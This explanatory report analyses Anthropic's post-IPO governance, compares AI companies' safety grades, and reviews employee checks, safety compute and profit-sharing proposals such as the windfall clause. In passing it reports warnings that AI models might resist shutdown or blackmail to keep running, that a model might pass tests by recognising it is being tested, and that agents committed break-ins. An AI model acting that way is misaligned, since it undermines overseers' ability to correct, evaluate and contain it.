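Anthropic's past caution is not evidence of how such a fight would end, because nobody has yet seen the trust impose caution on unwilling founders. Stavros Gadinis, who heads a centre for law and business at Berkeley, told NPR that agreement between the trust and the founders had helped them hold back Mythos for several months, at a time when they felt they were ahead.

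### If the founders want to change the trust's powers

The founders cannot rewrite the trust's rights with their 50.1% alone, because the Class T share has its own conditions for amendment. Before the listing, converting it into ordinary stock required the trust's consent and a large majority of several classes of shareholders, according to loops.

But after reading the prospectus, Zvi Mowshowitz concluded that the founders and employees together can overrule the trust. NPR describes this as a power to dissolve the trust, which requires the approval of all seven founders and a majority vote of shareholders with voting rights. Tallarita also thinks the founders and employees could unite against the trustees, for example over whether to delay a model for a couple of months of extra tests.

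Mowshowitz is therefore right that a route exists, but it is narrower than his summary suggests. Four of the seven founders can direct the Class F share, but all seven must agree to dissolve the trust, so any one of them can block that.

The difficulty of the other half of the test depends on which votes count. If the founders' 50.1% counts, they have a majority on their own. If only Class A shares count, founders and employees together have at most about a third of the votes and would need many outside investors to join them. Mowshowitz and Tallarita both describe an alliance with employees, which suggests that employees' votes matter and come from the special Class E shares. According to Mowshowitz, those votes depend almost entirely on how many shares each employee has pledged to charity. The employees who had pledged the most would then have the most say over the trust, though they might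 still want their chosen charities to receive as much money as possible.

A founder who wanted to protect the trust would also have to stay at Anthropic. The Straits Times' *Anthropic leaders to control AI lab via 'Founder LLC'* reports that founders can lose their place in Founder LLC if they quit, sell too many shares or do something that counts as "cause" for removal. A founder who resigned in protest would probably lose any power to block the others.

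Dissolving the trust would be a drastic and public step for a company that advertises it as a safeguard, so the founders would presumably not do it over a minor disagreement. But the possibility alone might be enough to sway the trustees, who have a reason to give way before anyone calls a vote if they believe that all seven founders and most of the staff oppose them.

### When the founders leave

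The founders' share has no fixed end date, but if fewer than three eligible members remain for 90 days in a row, a 450-day transition begins, after which Anthropic takes back the share without paying for it. Successors can also count as members, according to The Straits Times, so the arrangement may outlive the original seven. Even without successors, it could last for decades, since Dario Amodei is 43 and Daniela Amodei is 39.

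Class A shareholders would then elect the directors the trust does not choose. The board would also split into three groups serving three-year terms, with one group up for election each year. KSL explains that companies once used this arrangement to make hostile takeovers harder, since a buyer cannot replace the whole board at once.

The trust would be strongest after the founders had gone, because it would keep its right to elect a majority of the board and would no longer face them as a united group. Mowshowitz expects this to happen well after the extremely powerful AI that Anthropic anticipates has arrived, which would be too late for the decisions the trust was created to influence.

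### Who oversees safety on the board?

Nasdaq, where Anthropic is listed, normally requires independent directors to choose board candidates. It exempts a "controlled company", in which one holder can elect most of the directors. Anthropic qualifies because of the trust.

The exemption exists because the trust is powerful, but Anthropic has used it to give an insider more influence by putting Daniela Amodei, one of its founders, on the committee that handles nominations and governance. The committee can't veto new trustees, but it receives advance notice when the trustees plan to appoint one. A founder therefore learns who is about to join the body that is supposed to check the founders, and has time to object.

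The board also has a safety and risk committee. In October, its members were Narasimhan and Chris Liddell, a former Trump White House official, both appointed by the trust. Reed Hastings, the co-founder of Netflix and another trust appointee, is the lead independent director.

Narasimhan's background is relevant because a drug company also has to decide whether the evidence for a product's safety is good enough. But neither he nor Liddell is an AI researcher. OpenAI's nonprofit board has two, Zico Kolter and Paul Christiano, who are better placed to notice a weak technical safety argument. Anthropic's directors can hire experts to do this, but would need to choose people independent of the company's managers.

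### What Anthropic told investors

In its prospectus, Anthropic warned that its structure could lead to decisions that "may conflict with short, medium or long-term financial interests". As an example of business it had already turned down, it cited image and video generators, which it does not make because it wants to use its computing power for research and safety.

Anthropic also warned that advanced AI could pose "catastrophic or existential risks to humanity". CBS News' *Anthropic's IPO filing lists 93 pages of risks* adds that, according to the company, models might resist being shut down or even resort to blackmail to keep running. The company also told investors that staying at the frontier requires a continuous, overlapping series of new models.

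These statements are compatible only while Anthropic can test each model properly before the next one is due. Suppose a model needs six months of safety work and rivals are three months behind. Anthropic must then release the model with half the work undone or lose its place at the frontier. A long halt would therefore damage its business and its influence over how others build AI. David Hsu, a professor at the Wharton School, told CBS News that Anthropic is asking investors to fund a race towards more autonomous AI while acknowledging that capability could outpace safety.

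The warnings protect Anthropic legally because shareholders who lose money cannot easily claim to have been misled, whether they lost it because the company paused or because it kept releasing models and one of them caused a disaster.

When the shares started trading, Amodei made a stronger promise than anything in these warnings. He said Anthropic would pace the training and deployment of its systems, "taking as long as is necessary" to be confident that they were safe and would stay under human control. The Los Angeles Times' *Anthropic’s IPO caps an explosive growth period for the AI startup* (2026) reports that he told CNBC AI now lets the company drive at 200 miles an hour, up from 60, and that pacing means driving at perhaps 90. On that comparison, Anthropic would still be moving 50% faster than it did before AI sped up its research.

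### Critics and defenders

Mowshowitz calls the trust a good governance body but not an AI safety body. Anthropic wants its trustees to have expertise in AI safety, national security, public policy and social enterprise, but Shah, Bernanke and Fontaine are all better known for work outside AI safety. People like them can judge whether Anthropic's managers are honest and follow their own rules. They would find it harder to tell whether a model passed its tests only because it recognised that it was being tested, and they may have to rely on the company's staff for the answer.

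Popular AI (2026), in *Anthropic's IPO reveals who will really control Claude*, objects to how few people hold power. Buying Anthropic's shares or paying for its products gives people almost no influence over decisions about safety, access and acceptable use. The founders' financial interests strengthen this objection. Each sold about $280 million of stock in the offering and kept a stake worth billions. They have pledged most of their wealth to charity, but the charities also gain when the shares rise.

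Defenders can reply that ordinary shareholders would probably be worse guardians of Anthropic's purpose. If they controlled the board, they might replace its members after an expensive delay, while Anthropic's directors can wait without that fear. The trustees make no money from a release, and they are much more separate from Anthropic than most OpenAI Foundation directors are from OpenAI. Anthropic's founders have also stayed together for more than five years, and none of them alone has the power that Mark Zuckerberg has at Meta.

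This defence helps protect a cautious company from impatient investors who might push it to hurry. It does little if the founders themselves want to hurry, because the trustees must then act against people who know the technology better, have the staff's loyalty and may be able to dissolve the trust.

Some improvements would not require a new structure. The trust could fill its vacancies promptly, so that it actually has the majority it is entitled to. It could also add trustees who have spent their careers studying AI safety. In October, loops called on Anthropic to publish the trust agreement and a related voting agreement, both of which were secret at the time. Publishing them would help outsiders judge the safeguard much better, because they would know exactly what it takes to remove it.

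### The first weeks of trading

Anthropic's shares opened at $111.50 on 19 November (Constantin, 2026, *Anthropic shares jump 34% at open in record Nasdaq debut*). The next day they fell almost to the $83 offer price before closing at $88.91.

The stock's rise on the day Amodei announced the six-week training delay is weak evidence of investors' patience, because a stock that can lose about a quarter of its value in two days is a poor guide to what they think of any one decision. A six-week delay is also unlikely to set shareholders, founders and trustees against one another.

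## Does a company's structure change how it behaves?

Anthropic and OpenAI have the most unusual ownership structures among the frontier AI companies, and outside reviewers rate them highest for safety. Their structures may have made them more careful. But people who worry about AI may be the ones who choose such structures, and they might have run a careful company without one.

### What the safety grades show

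The Future of Life Institute's *AI Safety Index* (2026) grades nine companies on 37 indicators in six areas. The institute, a nonprofit that works to reduce large-scale risks, collected evidence up to 3 June 2026 and sent each company a survey. Seven outside experts graded the areas they knew best, and each chose how much weight to give each indicator. The overall score is the average of the six area grades on the American scale, which runs from 4.0 for an A to 0 for an F.

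| Company | Structure | Overall score | Governance | Existential safety |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | Public benefit corporation with a trust | 2.66 | B | D+ |
| OpenAI | Public benefit corporation under a nonprofit | 2.28 | C | D+ |
| Google DeepMind | Part of an ordinary corporation | 2.01 | C- | D |
| Meta | Ordinary corporation | 1.32 | D+ | F |
| Z.ai | Ordinary company | 0.88 | F | F |
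| Alibaba Cloud | Ordinary company | 0.87 | D- | F |
| xAI | Gave up benefit status in 2024 | 0.65 | F | F |
| DeepSeek | Ordinary company | 0.47 | F | F |
| Mistral | Ordinary company | 0.33 | F | F |

The two public benefit corporations average 2.47, compared with 0.93 for the other seven companies. But Google DeepMind, which is not a public benefit corporation, scores nearly as high as OpenAI. The three American companies that are not public benefit corporations range from 2.01 to 0.65, a spread twice as wide as the gap between Anthropic and Google DeepMind.

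The comparison is also partly circular, because public benefit status raises a company's score on one of the governance indicators. Without governance, the other five published grades average about 2.5 for Anthropic, 2.1 for OpenAI and 2.0 for Google DeepMind. Anthropic therefore leads even without credit for its structure, and OpenAI's lead over Google DeepMind is small either way.

Openness may explain some of the ranking. The five companies that answered the survey are also the top five, and the institute acknowledges that it can be hard to tell poor disclosure from poor practice. Mistral, which came last and did not answer, told AFP that the framework does not suit its approach to developing models, according to NDTV's *Global AI Firms Lag On Safety Measures, Report Warns*. Some indicators also reflect a view about policy. One is whether a company has endorsed a call to prohibit superintelligence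 until there is broad scientific agreement that it is safe, and a careful company might decline to endorse that call.

Only two of the nine companies have this structure, so even perfect grades could not show that it makes companies cautious. Anthropic's founders left OpenAI, presented their new company as the safer one and then designed its trust. Their views on safety could explain both the trust and the company's grades.

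A better test would follow companies whose structure changed, but only two such cases exist, and neither isolates the effect of structure. xAI's grade fell from D to F between the last two editions, long after it gave up benefit status, but by then SpaceX had bought it and it had stopped answering the survey. OpenAI got a C+ in the first edition after its restructuring and a C in the second, but a nonprofit controlled it throughout. The Future of Life Institute notes that xAI still described itself in court as a Nevada benefit corporation in May 2025, a year after it had stopped being one. If xAI's own court filings didn't reflect the change a year later, benefit status probably had little influence on its daily decisions.

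The reviewers found that Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Meta have all weakened or dropped earlier commitments to pause when a model becomes too dangerous. Two of these four leading companies have a public-benefit structure and two do not, so the structure did not prevent the retreat.

### What foundation-owned companies can teach

Denmark offers a much larger sample, because foundations control many of its companies. The Novo Nordisk Foundation, for instance, owns about 28% of the drug maker Novo Nordisk but has about 77% of the votes. The economist Steen Thomsen and his colleagues have studied such companies for three decades, mostly by comparing them with Danish companies that have other kinds of owners.

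In *Industrial Foundations as Long-Term Owners* (2018), Thomsen and colleagues found that foundation-owned companies replace their managers less often, borrow less and survive longer. In related work, they estimated that these companies were about six times as likely as others to last 40 years. Thomsen and Caspar Rose had earlier found that foundation ownership did not hurt the financial performance of companies listed in Copenhagen. An owner without a personal claim on the profits can therefore run a successful business for a long time.

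The survival figure probably exaggerates the effect of foundation ownership. Founders usually hand a company to a foundation after it has succeeded, so the group includes few weak companies. The researchers also measured profits, debt and survival, but not harm to the public. A foundation that has kept a brewer in business for a century has shown patience, but that is only part of what people want from the owner of a dangerous technology.

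*Managerial Distance and Virtual Ownership* (2013), by Henry Hansmann and Thomsen, is more directly relevant to OpenAI. They studied 113 foundation-owned Danish companies from 2003 to 2008 and measured how separate each company was from its foundation, for example whether the same people sat on both boards. The more separate companies performed substantially better. Performance again meant profit, and the link is a correlation. But the likely reason is that a separate board judges managers more objectively, and that should apply to safety too. At OpenAI, nine of the Foundation's eleven directors also appear to sit on the company's board.

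Foundations that control companies do not always favour caution. In October 2025, the Novo Nordisk Foundation wanted faster and more extensive change to Novo Nordisk's board than the board itself did. The chair and six other directors left, and the Foundation's chair took over as chair of the company. An owner with firm control can impose its judgement quickly, which benefits the public only if that judgement is good.

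The Danish experience with foundation ownership is harder to apply to frontier AI companies because they need so much money. The Carlsberg Foundation had to own more than half of the brewer's shares until 2007, when it changed its charter so that it could keep control with as little as a quarter of them. The next year, Carlsberg issued new shares to help buy much of the British brewer Scottish & Newcastle. Carlsberg was 160 years old when the charter changed, while OpenAI's nonprofit went from a right to nearly all profits above a cap to a stake of about a quarter within ten years of its founding. Foundation-owned companies typically borrow little and grow from their own earnings, which a frontier AI company cannot do while it owes hundreds of billions of dollars for computing power.

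### How public benefit corporations perform and report

There is less research on public benefit corporations, because the form is new and most of the companies are small and private. In *The Future or Fancy?* (2021), Michael Dorff, James Hicks and Steven Davidoff Solomon examined nearly 300 that had raised venture capital and found ordinary venture capital firms among their investors. The structure evidently does not deter such investors. They may like the mission, or they may not expect it to cost them much.

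The record on reporting is worse. In *An Early Report on Benefit Reports*, Haskell Murray found that fewer than one in ten of the early American benefit corporations he checked had published the annual reports their states required. Neither study measured whether the companies treated the public better than their competitors did.

Anthropic reports more than Delaware law requires. The law requires a statement to shareholders every two years, but Anthropic made its *2026 Public Benefit Report* (2026) public and plans to issue one every year. The report assesses progress on five goals, from solving the technical problems of AI safety to sharing AI's benefits with everyone, and ends with commentary from the Long-Term Benefit Trust. Outsiders could in principle check some of its figures, such as the more than 33,000 serious security flaws that defenders used Claude to find in widely used software.

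However, Anthropic chose the goals and wrote the assessment, and several of the goals depend mostly on other people. A company could make no progress on turning safety into "a universal practice backstopped by law" and reasonably blame Congress. Critics can quote the report next year, which is useful, but it is weak evidence that the company's legal form changed any decision.

### How a company can drift while its charter stays the same

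Oliver Hart and Luigi Zingales explain in *Companies Should Maximize Shareholder Welfare Not Market Value* (2017) how a company can become less ethical than its shareholders want. They call this "amoral drift".

In an invented example, 10,000 people own equal parts of a careful company. A buyer offers $1 billion more than the company is worth because the buyer plans to cut safety measures. Each owner would gain $100,000 from the sale but would give up $200,000 to prevent the harm it would cause. If the owners voted together, they would all vote to stay careful. But each decides separately whether to sell. If one person's refusal has only a 1% chance of stopping the takeover, that person would give up $100,000 for a chance worth $2,000 to them, so all the owners sell.

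A takeover is unlikely at Anthropic or OpenAI because their charters protect them against it. But the same reasoning applies to anyone who supplies something the company needs to operate. An engineer who moves to a faster rival, or an investor who demands better terms in return for funding, changes little alone. A Harvard Law Review note, *Amoral Drift in AI Corporate Governance* (2025), argues that AI companies' unusual structures may not withstand such pressure.

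OpenAI's history fits this argument well. Its nonprofit had full legal control in 2023 and still could not keep Sam Altman out, and investors' conditions later helped end the cap on profits. Military work shows the same pattern across the industry. The *AI Safety Index* records that Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Meta all reversed bans on military uses between 2024 and 2026, though Anthropic gave up a Pentagon contract rather than allow unrestricted use of its model.

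One weakness of the drift argument is that almost any change can be called drift, including one a company makes because it has learned something. Anthropic said its old promise to pause had become hard to apply and could leave the least careful companies in charge, and both points have some merit. Drift is easier to suspect when several companies with different structures and stated reasons all change their rules in ways that make them more money.

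### Do employees act as a check?

A frontier AI company depends on a few thousand people it cannot easily replace, so they have more influence than most employees. In July 2026, more than 1,000 of them petitioned for a way to slow development. Two months later, Jacob Coxon resigned from Anthropic after three years of research there and at OpenAI. He wrote that both companies cared more about beating their competitors than about safety, and that some people working on AI believe it could threaten human life by the end of the decade. Fortune reports that two current Anthropic employees publicly agreed with him.

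Axios' *Scoop* (2026) reports that Coxon left two months before any of his shares would have vested. This is good evidence that he believes his warning, though not that his forecast is correct. Sceptics who think such warnings are a way to raise a company's valuation have to explain why he would give up his shares first.

Jon Benton also resigned from Anthropic in 2026, and both it and OpenAI have lost other prominent employees over safety in recent years.

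Coxon's resignation may have had some effect. Amodei published his call to slow down four days later, and Altman also backed a slower pace within days. Ghaffary writes in *Anthropic says Claude drives over 25% of its research and development* that the resignation gave new momentum to public anxiety about the danger. But the companies were already dealing with break-ins by their agents, so the timing alone cannot show that the resignation changed their plans.

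Staff pressure has also worked against caution. In 2023 nearly all of OpenAI's employees threatened to leave unless the nonprofit's board reinstated Altman. The difference may lie partly in what employees stood to lose. Altman's dismissal threatened the value of their shares and possibly the company's survival, whereas employees who sign a petition to slow the whole industry risk much less, because their employer would not have to fall behind.

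Google's employees won a concession that did not last. In 2018, thousands of them objected to a Pentagon project that used AI to analyse drone footage. Google let the contract lapse and promised not to build AI for weapons, but it dropped that promise in 2025. In 2026, an engineer at Google DeepMind told a British employment tribunal that the company had unfairly dismissed him after he protested against its military work for Israel. Google denies dismissing him for his opinions.

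Another drawback of resignation is that when someone leaves over safety, the remaining staff are on average a little less worried about it, and the company has one fewer person who could object to its next decision.

Automation may weaken employees' influence more than anything else. Soni reports in *Anthropic says Claude now leads a quarter of work* that Claude led 26% of the company's AI research and development in August, up from 1% in March, and that about 30,000 AI agents were working on its main internal platform at once. Claude did none of this work fully autonomously, so people are still essential. But threatening to walk out gives employees less leverage when the company can do more of the work without them.

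### Can employees report a danger safely?

An employee who stays needs a way to report a problem without losing their job. The *AI Safety Index* rates companies' whistleblowing policies from 0 to 10 and again finds little difference by structure. Anthropic gets 5.7, Google 5.6, OpenAI 5.4 and Meta 4.7, while xAI gets 1.0. OpenAI gets full marks for confirming a report within seven days and giving feedback within three months, and Anthropic gets none for either. No company gets any credit for measuring how well its system works.

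The companies differ more in their conduct than in their written policies. Meta enforced a non-disparagement agreement against Sarah Wynn-Williams, a former policy director who wrote a critical memoir, and she faces fines of $50,000 for each breach. OpenAI dismissed an executive, Ryan Beiermeister, in January 2026 after she opposed a planned erotic feature in ChatGPT. The company said it dismissed her for sexual discrimination. The reviewers knew of no recent retaliation case at Anthropic, which gave up non-disparagement clauses in severance agreements in 2024. This record favours Anthropic, but it would not include cases that were never made public.

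California's SB 53 and Illinois's SB 315 now forbid retaliation against certain employees who tell the authorities about a specific and substantial danger from a catastrophic risk, or about a violation of the law itself. Developers must also offer an anonymous internal reporting channel and give monthly updates to anyone who uses it. In California the protection covers only employees whose job includes assessing or managing the risk of critical safety incidents, so an engineer outside the safety teams who notices a problem may not qualify. The laws also don't clearly help someone with Coxon's complaint that the whole race is reckless.

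### How much computing power goes to safety?

The best available measure of a company's effort on safety is the share of its computing power that it uses for safety work, because computing power is scarce and could otherwise be used to make models more capable. Grades and policies are weak evidence of that effort.

Anthropic's share of about 6% covers all its AI research in the week of 13 to 20 July 2026. For research carried out by AI, the share was 12%. Soni notes that Anthropic called the figures conservative because it put work that advanced safety and capability equally under capability.

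Whether 6% is too little depends on what the work achieves. Some safety research needs many good people but few chips, and one week may not be typical. Still, Anthropic, the company with the strongest safety reputation, spent less than a tenth of its research computing on safety that week, even with a public-benefit charter and a trust.

No other frontier company has published a figure that allows a direct comparison. The closest is OpenAI's promise in July 2023 to devote 20% of the computing power it had secured by then, over four years, to controlling superintelligent AI. OpenAI dissolved the team in charge in May 2024, and Fortune reported that month that the team had never received the promised share. A nonprofit had full legal control of OpenAI throughout that time.

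Outsiders also need to be able to check such figures. Anthropic says in *Measurements for understanding the pace of AI development inside frontier labs* that embedded evaluators will monitor key metrics of this kind. For an earlier review, METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), Anthropic gave the reviewers internal data and interviews but then redacted most of the evidence they had found most informative. METR could still publish its main conclusions and disclose that there were redactions.

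Sam McCandlish, an Anthropic co-founder, accepted that the redactions make METR's work harder to check. He argued that the details were commercially sensitive and could show rivals how to go faster, according to a reply quoted in ETV Bharat's *Anthropic Is Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* (2026). That concern is reasonable for research methods, but it would be a poor reason to hide how a company divides its computing power, since a percentage doesn't show rivals how to do the research.

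### Risk officers, auditors and board committees

A company can also change how decisions reach its board without changing who owns it. Banks and other dangerous businesses commonly use three devices:

- a chief risk officer, who tracks the dangers and can challenge other managers
- an internal audit team, which checks whether the safety process works and reports to the board
- a risk committee of directors, which receives both sets of findings

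The best evidence for strong, independent risk managers comes from banking. *Stronger Risk Controls, Lower Risk* (2013), by Andrew Ellul and Vijay Yerramilli, scored American bank holding companies on how strong and independent their risk managers were, using measures such as the risk officer's pay relative to the chief executive's. Banks that scored higher before the 2008 financial crisis had fewer bad loans and less risk of extreme losses during it. Vincent Aebi, Gabriele Sabato and Markus Schmid found in 2012 that banks did better in the crisis if the risk officer reported to the board rather than to the chief executive.

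These are correlations too, and a cautious bank is more likely to hire a powerful risk officer. A bank's risk officer also has decades of loan losses to work from, while nobody has a record of AI catastrophes. But the finding about reporting lines is easy to act on, and it exposes a weakness at the leading AI companies. At Anthropic, the Responsible Scaling Officer makes decisions jointly with the chief executive. At OpenAI, the chief executive can overrule the Safety Advisory Group's recommendations, and the index's reviewers want OpenAI to remove that power. The reviewers could not tell which internal body at Google DeepMind can halt a release without the executives' agreement, and they recommend that the company add an executive risk officer and independent audit.

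Jonas Schuett argues in *Frontier AI Developers Need an Internal Audit Function* (2023) that auditors inside the company could tell the board when safety practices do not work and give whistleblowers somebody to approach. He recognises that such auditors may lack independence or technical skill. At OpenAI, for example, an audit team that reported to the board would have been well placed to notice that safety researchers were not getting the computing power the company had promised them.

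*The strongest AI bills yet* (Hashim, Irwin and Ford, 2026) reports that a White House body called the SI Force has given frontier developers until 31 December to hire external safety auditors. Internal auditors can follow a decision from week to week and know whom to ask, but they work for the company whose launch they might delay.

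## How could the gains be shared, and what has been promised or paid?

Nearly all the gains from AI can go to a company's owners even if the company passes every safety audit. *Democratising AI* (2023) gives several reasons for sharing them more widely. Automation may put people out of work, and countries without AI companies may fall further behind. AI models also get much of their value from training data that people produced over centuries, so there is a case for paying something back.

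The companies have little profit to share so far. Investors valued OpenAI at $1.25 trillion in November 2026, but it had an adjusted operating loss of $10.9 billion in the third quarter, according to Interfax-Ukraine's *OpenAI holds a $15 billion investment round*. CNA's *OpenAI expects cash burn to surge to $45 billion in 2026* (2026) reports that the company is on track to use up another $40 billion in 2027. Most of what the companies have offered is therefore a promise, and its value depends on whether anyone can enforce it.

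### The windfall clause

O'Keefe, Cihon and colleagues (2020), in *The Windfall Clause*, proposed that AI companies sign a binding promise to give away part of their profits if those profits ever become extraordinarily large. The share would rise in steps, like an income tax, and the steps would depend on the size of the world economy:

| Annual profit as a share of world output | Share of the profit in this bracket that the company gives away |
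|---|---|
| Up to 0.1% | Nothing |
| 0.1% to 1% | 1% |
| 1% to 10% | 20% |
| Above 10% | 50% |

Suppose world output is $120 trillion a year, close to its present level, and a company earns $2.4 trillion in profit. The company owes nothing on the first $120 billion. It owes 1% of the next $1.08 trillion, or $10.8 billion, and 20% of the remaining $1.2 trillion, or $240 billion. The total is about $251 billion, a little over a tenth of its profit.

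| Annual profit | Amount owed | Share of profit |
|---|---|---|
| $100 billion | Nothing | 0% |
| $500 billion | $3.8 billion | 0.8% |
| $1.2 trillion | $10.8 billion | 0.9% |
| $2.4 trillion | $251 billion | 10.5% |
| $5 trillion | $771 billion | 15.4% |

These thresholds are so high that the clause would apply only to extreme profits, not to ordinary large fortunes. When O'Keefe and colleagues wrote, only the oil company Saudi Aramco earned enough to owe anything. OpenAI expects revenue of $105 billion in 2027, and it would owe nothing even if all of that were profit.

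The high thresholds also make the clause cheap to sign. In a shorter version of the proposal, O'Keefe, Flynn and colleagues (2019) imagined a company with a 1% chance of earning $5 trillion a year from 2060. It would then owe $488 billion a year, because they expected a larger world economy by that date. They estimated the cost to the company in 2019 at $649 million, after allowing for the long wait and the low odds. The 10% discount rate they say they used gives about $1.1 billion, which is still a small one-time cost for a large company.

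A low expected cost also matters legally, because directors of an ordinary corporation can usually justify a modest donation as good for the business. O'Keefe and colleagues compare the Windfall Clause to stock options, which cost a company little when it grants them but can later be worth billions.

This argument weakens as large profits become more likely and closer in time. If the same company had a 20% chance of reaching those profits, and the first payment were 15 years away, the expected cost would be about $257 billion. O'Keefe and colleagues warned that companies would become less willing to sign once they expected a windfall. No frontier AI company is known to have signed. The nearest equivalent was OpenAI's cap on investors' profits, which it abolished in 2025.

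### Could a company escape the clause?

Under the proposal, a company would sign the clause with a distributor, an organisation that receives the money and passes it on. The distributor could sue if the company did not pay. American courts have traditionally been willing to enforce promises to charities, even when the charity gave nothing in return.

A company that owed hundreds of billions of dollars would look hard for a way out. The proposal has reasonable answers to three of the obvious ones:

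- The company could assign its profits to a subsidiary. The contract can prevent this by covering the parent company and adding up the profits of everything it owns.
- It could pay the money to shareholders first. American companies may pay dividends only from what is left after counting their debts, and a binding clause creates a debt. For English law, *England & Wales & Windfalls* recommends stating the contract's purpose, requiring good faith and banning specific tricks.
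- It could sell its AI to a company that has not signed. But the sale price would count as profit, so a fair price would itself trigger the clause.

A company that never declares a large profit is harder to deal with. It could spend its income on data centres year after year while its rising share price made its owners rich. O'Keefe and colleagues suggest basing the payment on the company's market value instead, because managers cannot easily hold that down without upsetting shareholders. But a company might then owe money in a year when it made a loss, as OpenAI would today.

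The clause also binds only the company, not its people. Anthropic's founders left OpenAI and built a rival worth more than a trillion dollars, and a windfall clause at OpenAI would not have bound Anthropic. Founders who leave have to give up their models, chips and contracts, which are expensive to replace. Investors might still fund them, since a new company without the clause could offer higher returns.

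O'Keefe and colleagues acknowledge that investors may prefer companies that have not signed. They suggest that signatories pay in shares instead of cash, and keep the right to sell new shares with a better claim on the profits. Selling those new shares would help a company raise money but weaken the public's claim.

Jan Leike, an AI safety researcher, objected that nobody could write a contract strong enough to make the company pay. O'Keefe published the criticism as *Jan Leike: On the windfall clause* (2022). Leike argued that if a company with $11 trillion in annual profits owed most of it, it could rationally spend up to $10 trillion on lawyers to escape a single year's payment. If the contract had cost $10 million to draft, the company could outspend the drafters by a million to one. By comparison, McDonald's spent several million dollars in an English libel case against two campaigners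 who spent about £30,000, a ratio of less than a thousand to one.

One reader replied that extra lawyers stop helping at some point, and whoever is due to receive trillions also has a reason to spend heavily on the case. O'Keefe therefore recommends naming one recipient or a few, since billions of claimants would struggle to organise a lawsuit. He also recommends making the company pay the recipients' legal costs and turning its obligation into a financial security, which he thinks would be easier to enforce.

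These measures would help in a working legal system. But a company earning several percent of world output would be one of the most powerful organisations in history, and might be able to bribe or threaten the people who enforce the law. O'Keefe and colleagues concede that the clause cannot prevent this.

### Would sharing the prize make the race safer?

A windfall clause might also reduce the pressure to cut corners, because a company that loses the race would still get something it values. *Safe Transformative AI via a Windfall Clause* (Bova, Müller and Harack, 2021) adds the clause to the race model of Armstrong and colleagues.

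In the earlier example from that model, team A had a capability of 0.9, team B had 0.6, and enmity was 0.5. Competition drove A's safety down to 0.6, which left a 40% chance of disaster. Suppose the winner must give away half of its prize, and both teams consider a donated dollar 80% as good as one they keep. If A wins with complete safety, the outcome is worth 0.65 to B, up from 0.5. B could still win by cutting its own safety to just under 0.7, but that would be worth only about 0.63 to B, so it has no reason to try. A can therefore be completely safe and still win. A's payoff rises from 0.6 to 0.9, and B's from 0.3 to 0.65.

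Bova and colleagues find that companies gain most from signing the clause when the race is most dangerous, and that they rarely want to withdraw after learning who is ahead. But the authors assume that the winner pays, and in their design the clause takes effect only if every competitor signs, so one refusal would stop it.

The result depends on who chooses the causes. If A could pick causes that it valued as much as its own profits, and that B disliked as much as A's profits, the clause would have no effect and A's safety would fall back to 0.6.

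*A Windfall Clause for CEO could worsen AI race dynamics* argues that the effect could be even worse. A chief executive who owns 10% of a company would normally receive 10% of its profits. If the company had to donate half its profits, the chief executive would receive only 5% but might control who received the donated half. Someone with strong political views might prefer that, and rivals with different views would have more reason to race. The essay proposes that all companies name the same recipients in advance. O'Keefe and colleagues describe outside trusts that would receive the money, but a company that signed a vaguer promise could still appoint allies as trustees.

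### What has the OpenAI Foundation paid out?

A nonprofit that owns shares in a company can sell some of them or borrow against them before the company makes a profit. The OpenAI Foundation is by far the largest example, with about $167 billion in shares and rights to shares at the end of 2025.

The OpenAI Foundation gave away about $41 million that year, roughly $1 for every $4,000 it held. Nearly all of this came from a $50 million programme for community organisations, according to Observer's *Bret Taylor Leads OpenAI Foundation's $1B Drive for A.I. Safety and Health* (2026).

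The Foundation's giving has since grown quickly. In March 2026 it promised to give at least $1 billion within a year. The Chinese article *OpenAI's nonprofit foundation reaches $167 billion in assets*, from TMTPost, reports that by early December the Foundation had approved $1 billion of grants in eight months and paid out several hundred million dollars. It has also promised $25 billion for health and for making society more resilient to AI, but WTOP News notes that it set no time frame.

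| | Amount | Share of the $167 billion |
|---|---|---|
| Grants in 2024 | $7.6 million | Less than 0.01% |
| Grants in 2025 | About $41 million | 0.02% |
| Grants approved in eight months of 2026 | $1 billion | 0.6% |
| One year at the 5% rate for private foundations | $8.4 billion | 5% |
| Promised in October 2025, with no deadline | $25 billion | 15% |

American private foundations must generally pay out about 5% of their investments each year. The OpenAI Foundation is not a private foundation, as Slashdot points out, so it has no such minimum. At $1 billion a year, it would need 25 years to keep its $25 billion promise.

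The Foundation has good reasons not to spend everything at once. It started 2025 with only about $14 million on hand, and it can't easily sell large blocks of shares in an unlisted company. A charity that gives away more than 20 times as much as the year before may also choose its grants badly. Waiting has also given the Foundation more to spend, because the shares have risen. If it still owns about 21% of OpenAI, its stake was worth roughly $260 billion at November's valuation.

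But nearly all of this wealth is in a single company that loses money. If the shares lost half their value, the Foundation would lose $130 billion, equal to 130 years of giving at $1 billion a year. A larger grant in 2040 also wouldn't help a patient who needs a treatment soon or a worker who loses a job in 2027.

The Foundation's board chooses the grants, and most of its members also sit on the company's board. Several programme leaders also come from the company. Wojciech Zaremba, an OpenAI co-founder, leads the work on AI resilience, which includes making AI tools safer for young people and preparing for biological threats. Anna Makanju, a former OpenAI vice president, is responsible for grants to civil society. Jacob Trefethen, who leads the work on diseases, came from Coefficient Giving, an outside grantmaker.

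Former OpenAI executives may know the technology well, but researchers who want to study whether ChatGPT harms children may have to ask the people who made it for funding. An advisory commission that included the labour leader Dolores Huerta urged OpenAI's nonprofit to give much more and to consult communities about how AI was affecting them, but the advice was not binding.

The two attorneys general who oversee the Foundation could enforce a yearly minimum much more easily than a $25 billion promise with no deadline.

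### Does the Anthropic founders' pledge bind them?

The Straits Times reports that Anthropic's seven co-founders have pledged to give 80% of their shares in the company to charity, and that they repeated the pledge in the prospectus. Each co-founder's stake was worth about $23 billion, so the pledge was worth about $129 billion in total, or about 7% of the company.

The founders made the pledge in public, so breaking it would badly damage their reputations. But it would be hard to enforce in court. The American rule that favours charities helps an organisation that was promised money, and a pledge to give to "charitable causes" in general does not identify one. Anthropic's shareholders would also struggle to show that they had lost anything if a founder kept the shares.

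Even if the founders keep their word, the money may take a long time to reach anyone. Founders could put their shares into foundations they control and get credit years before the foundations spend the money. Elon Musk signed a similar promise, the Giving Pledge, in 2012. The Indonesian article *Musk Foundation's donations reach 7.29 trillion rupiah* (2026) reports that his foundation gave away nearly $400 million in 2025, but more than three-quarters of it went to another nonprofit Musk had founded, which runs a school in Texas. Meanwhile, the foundation's assets grew by more than $1 billion, to about $16 billion.

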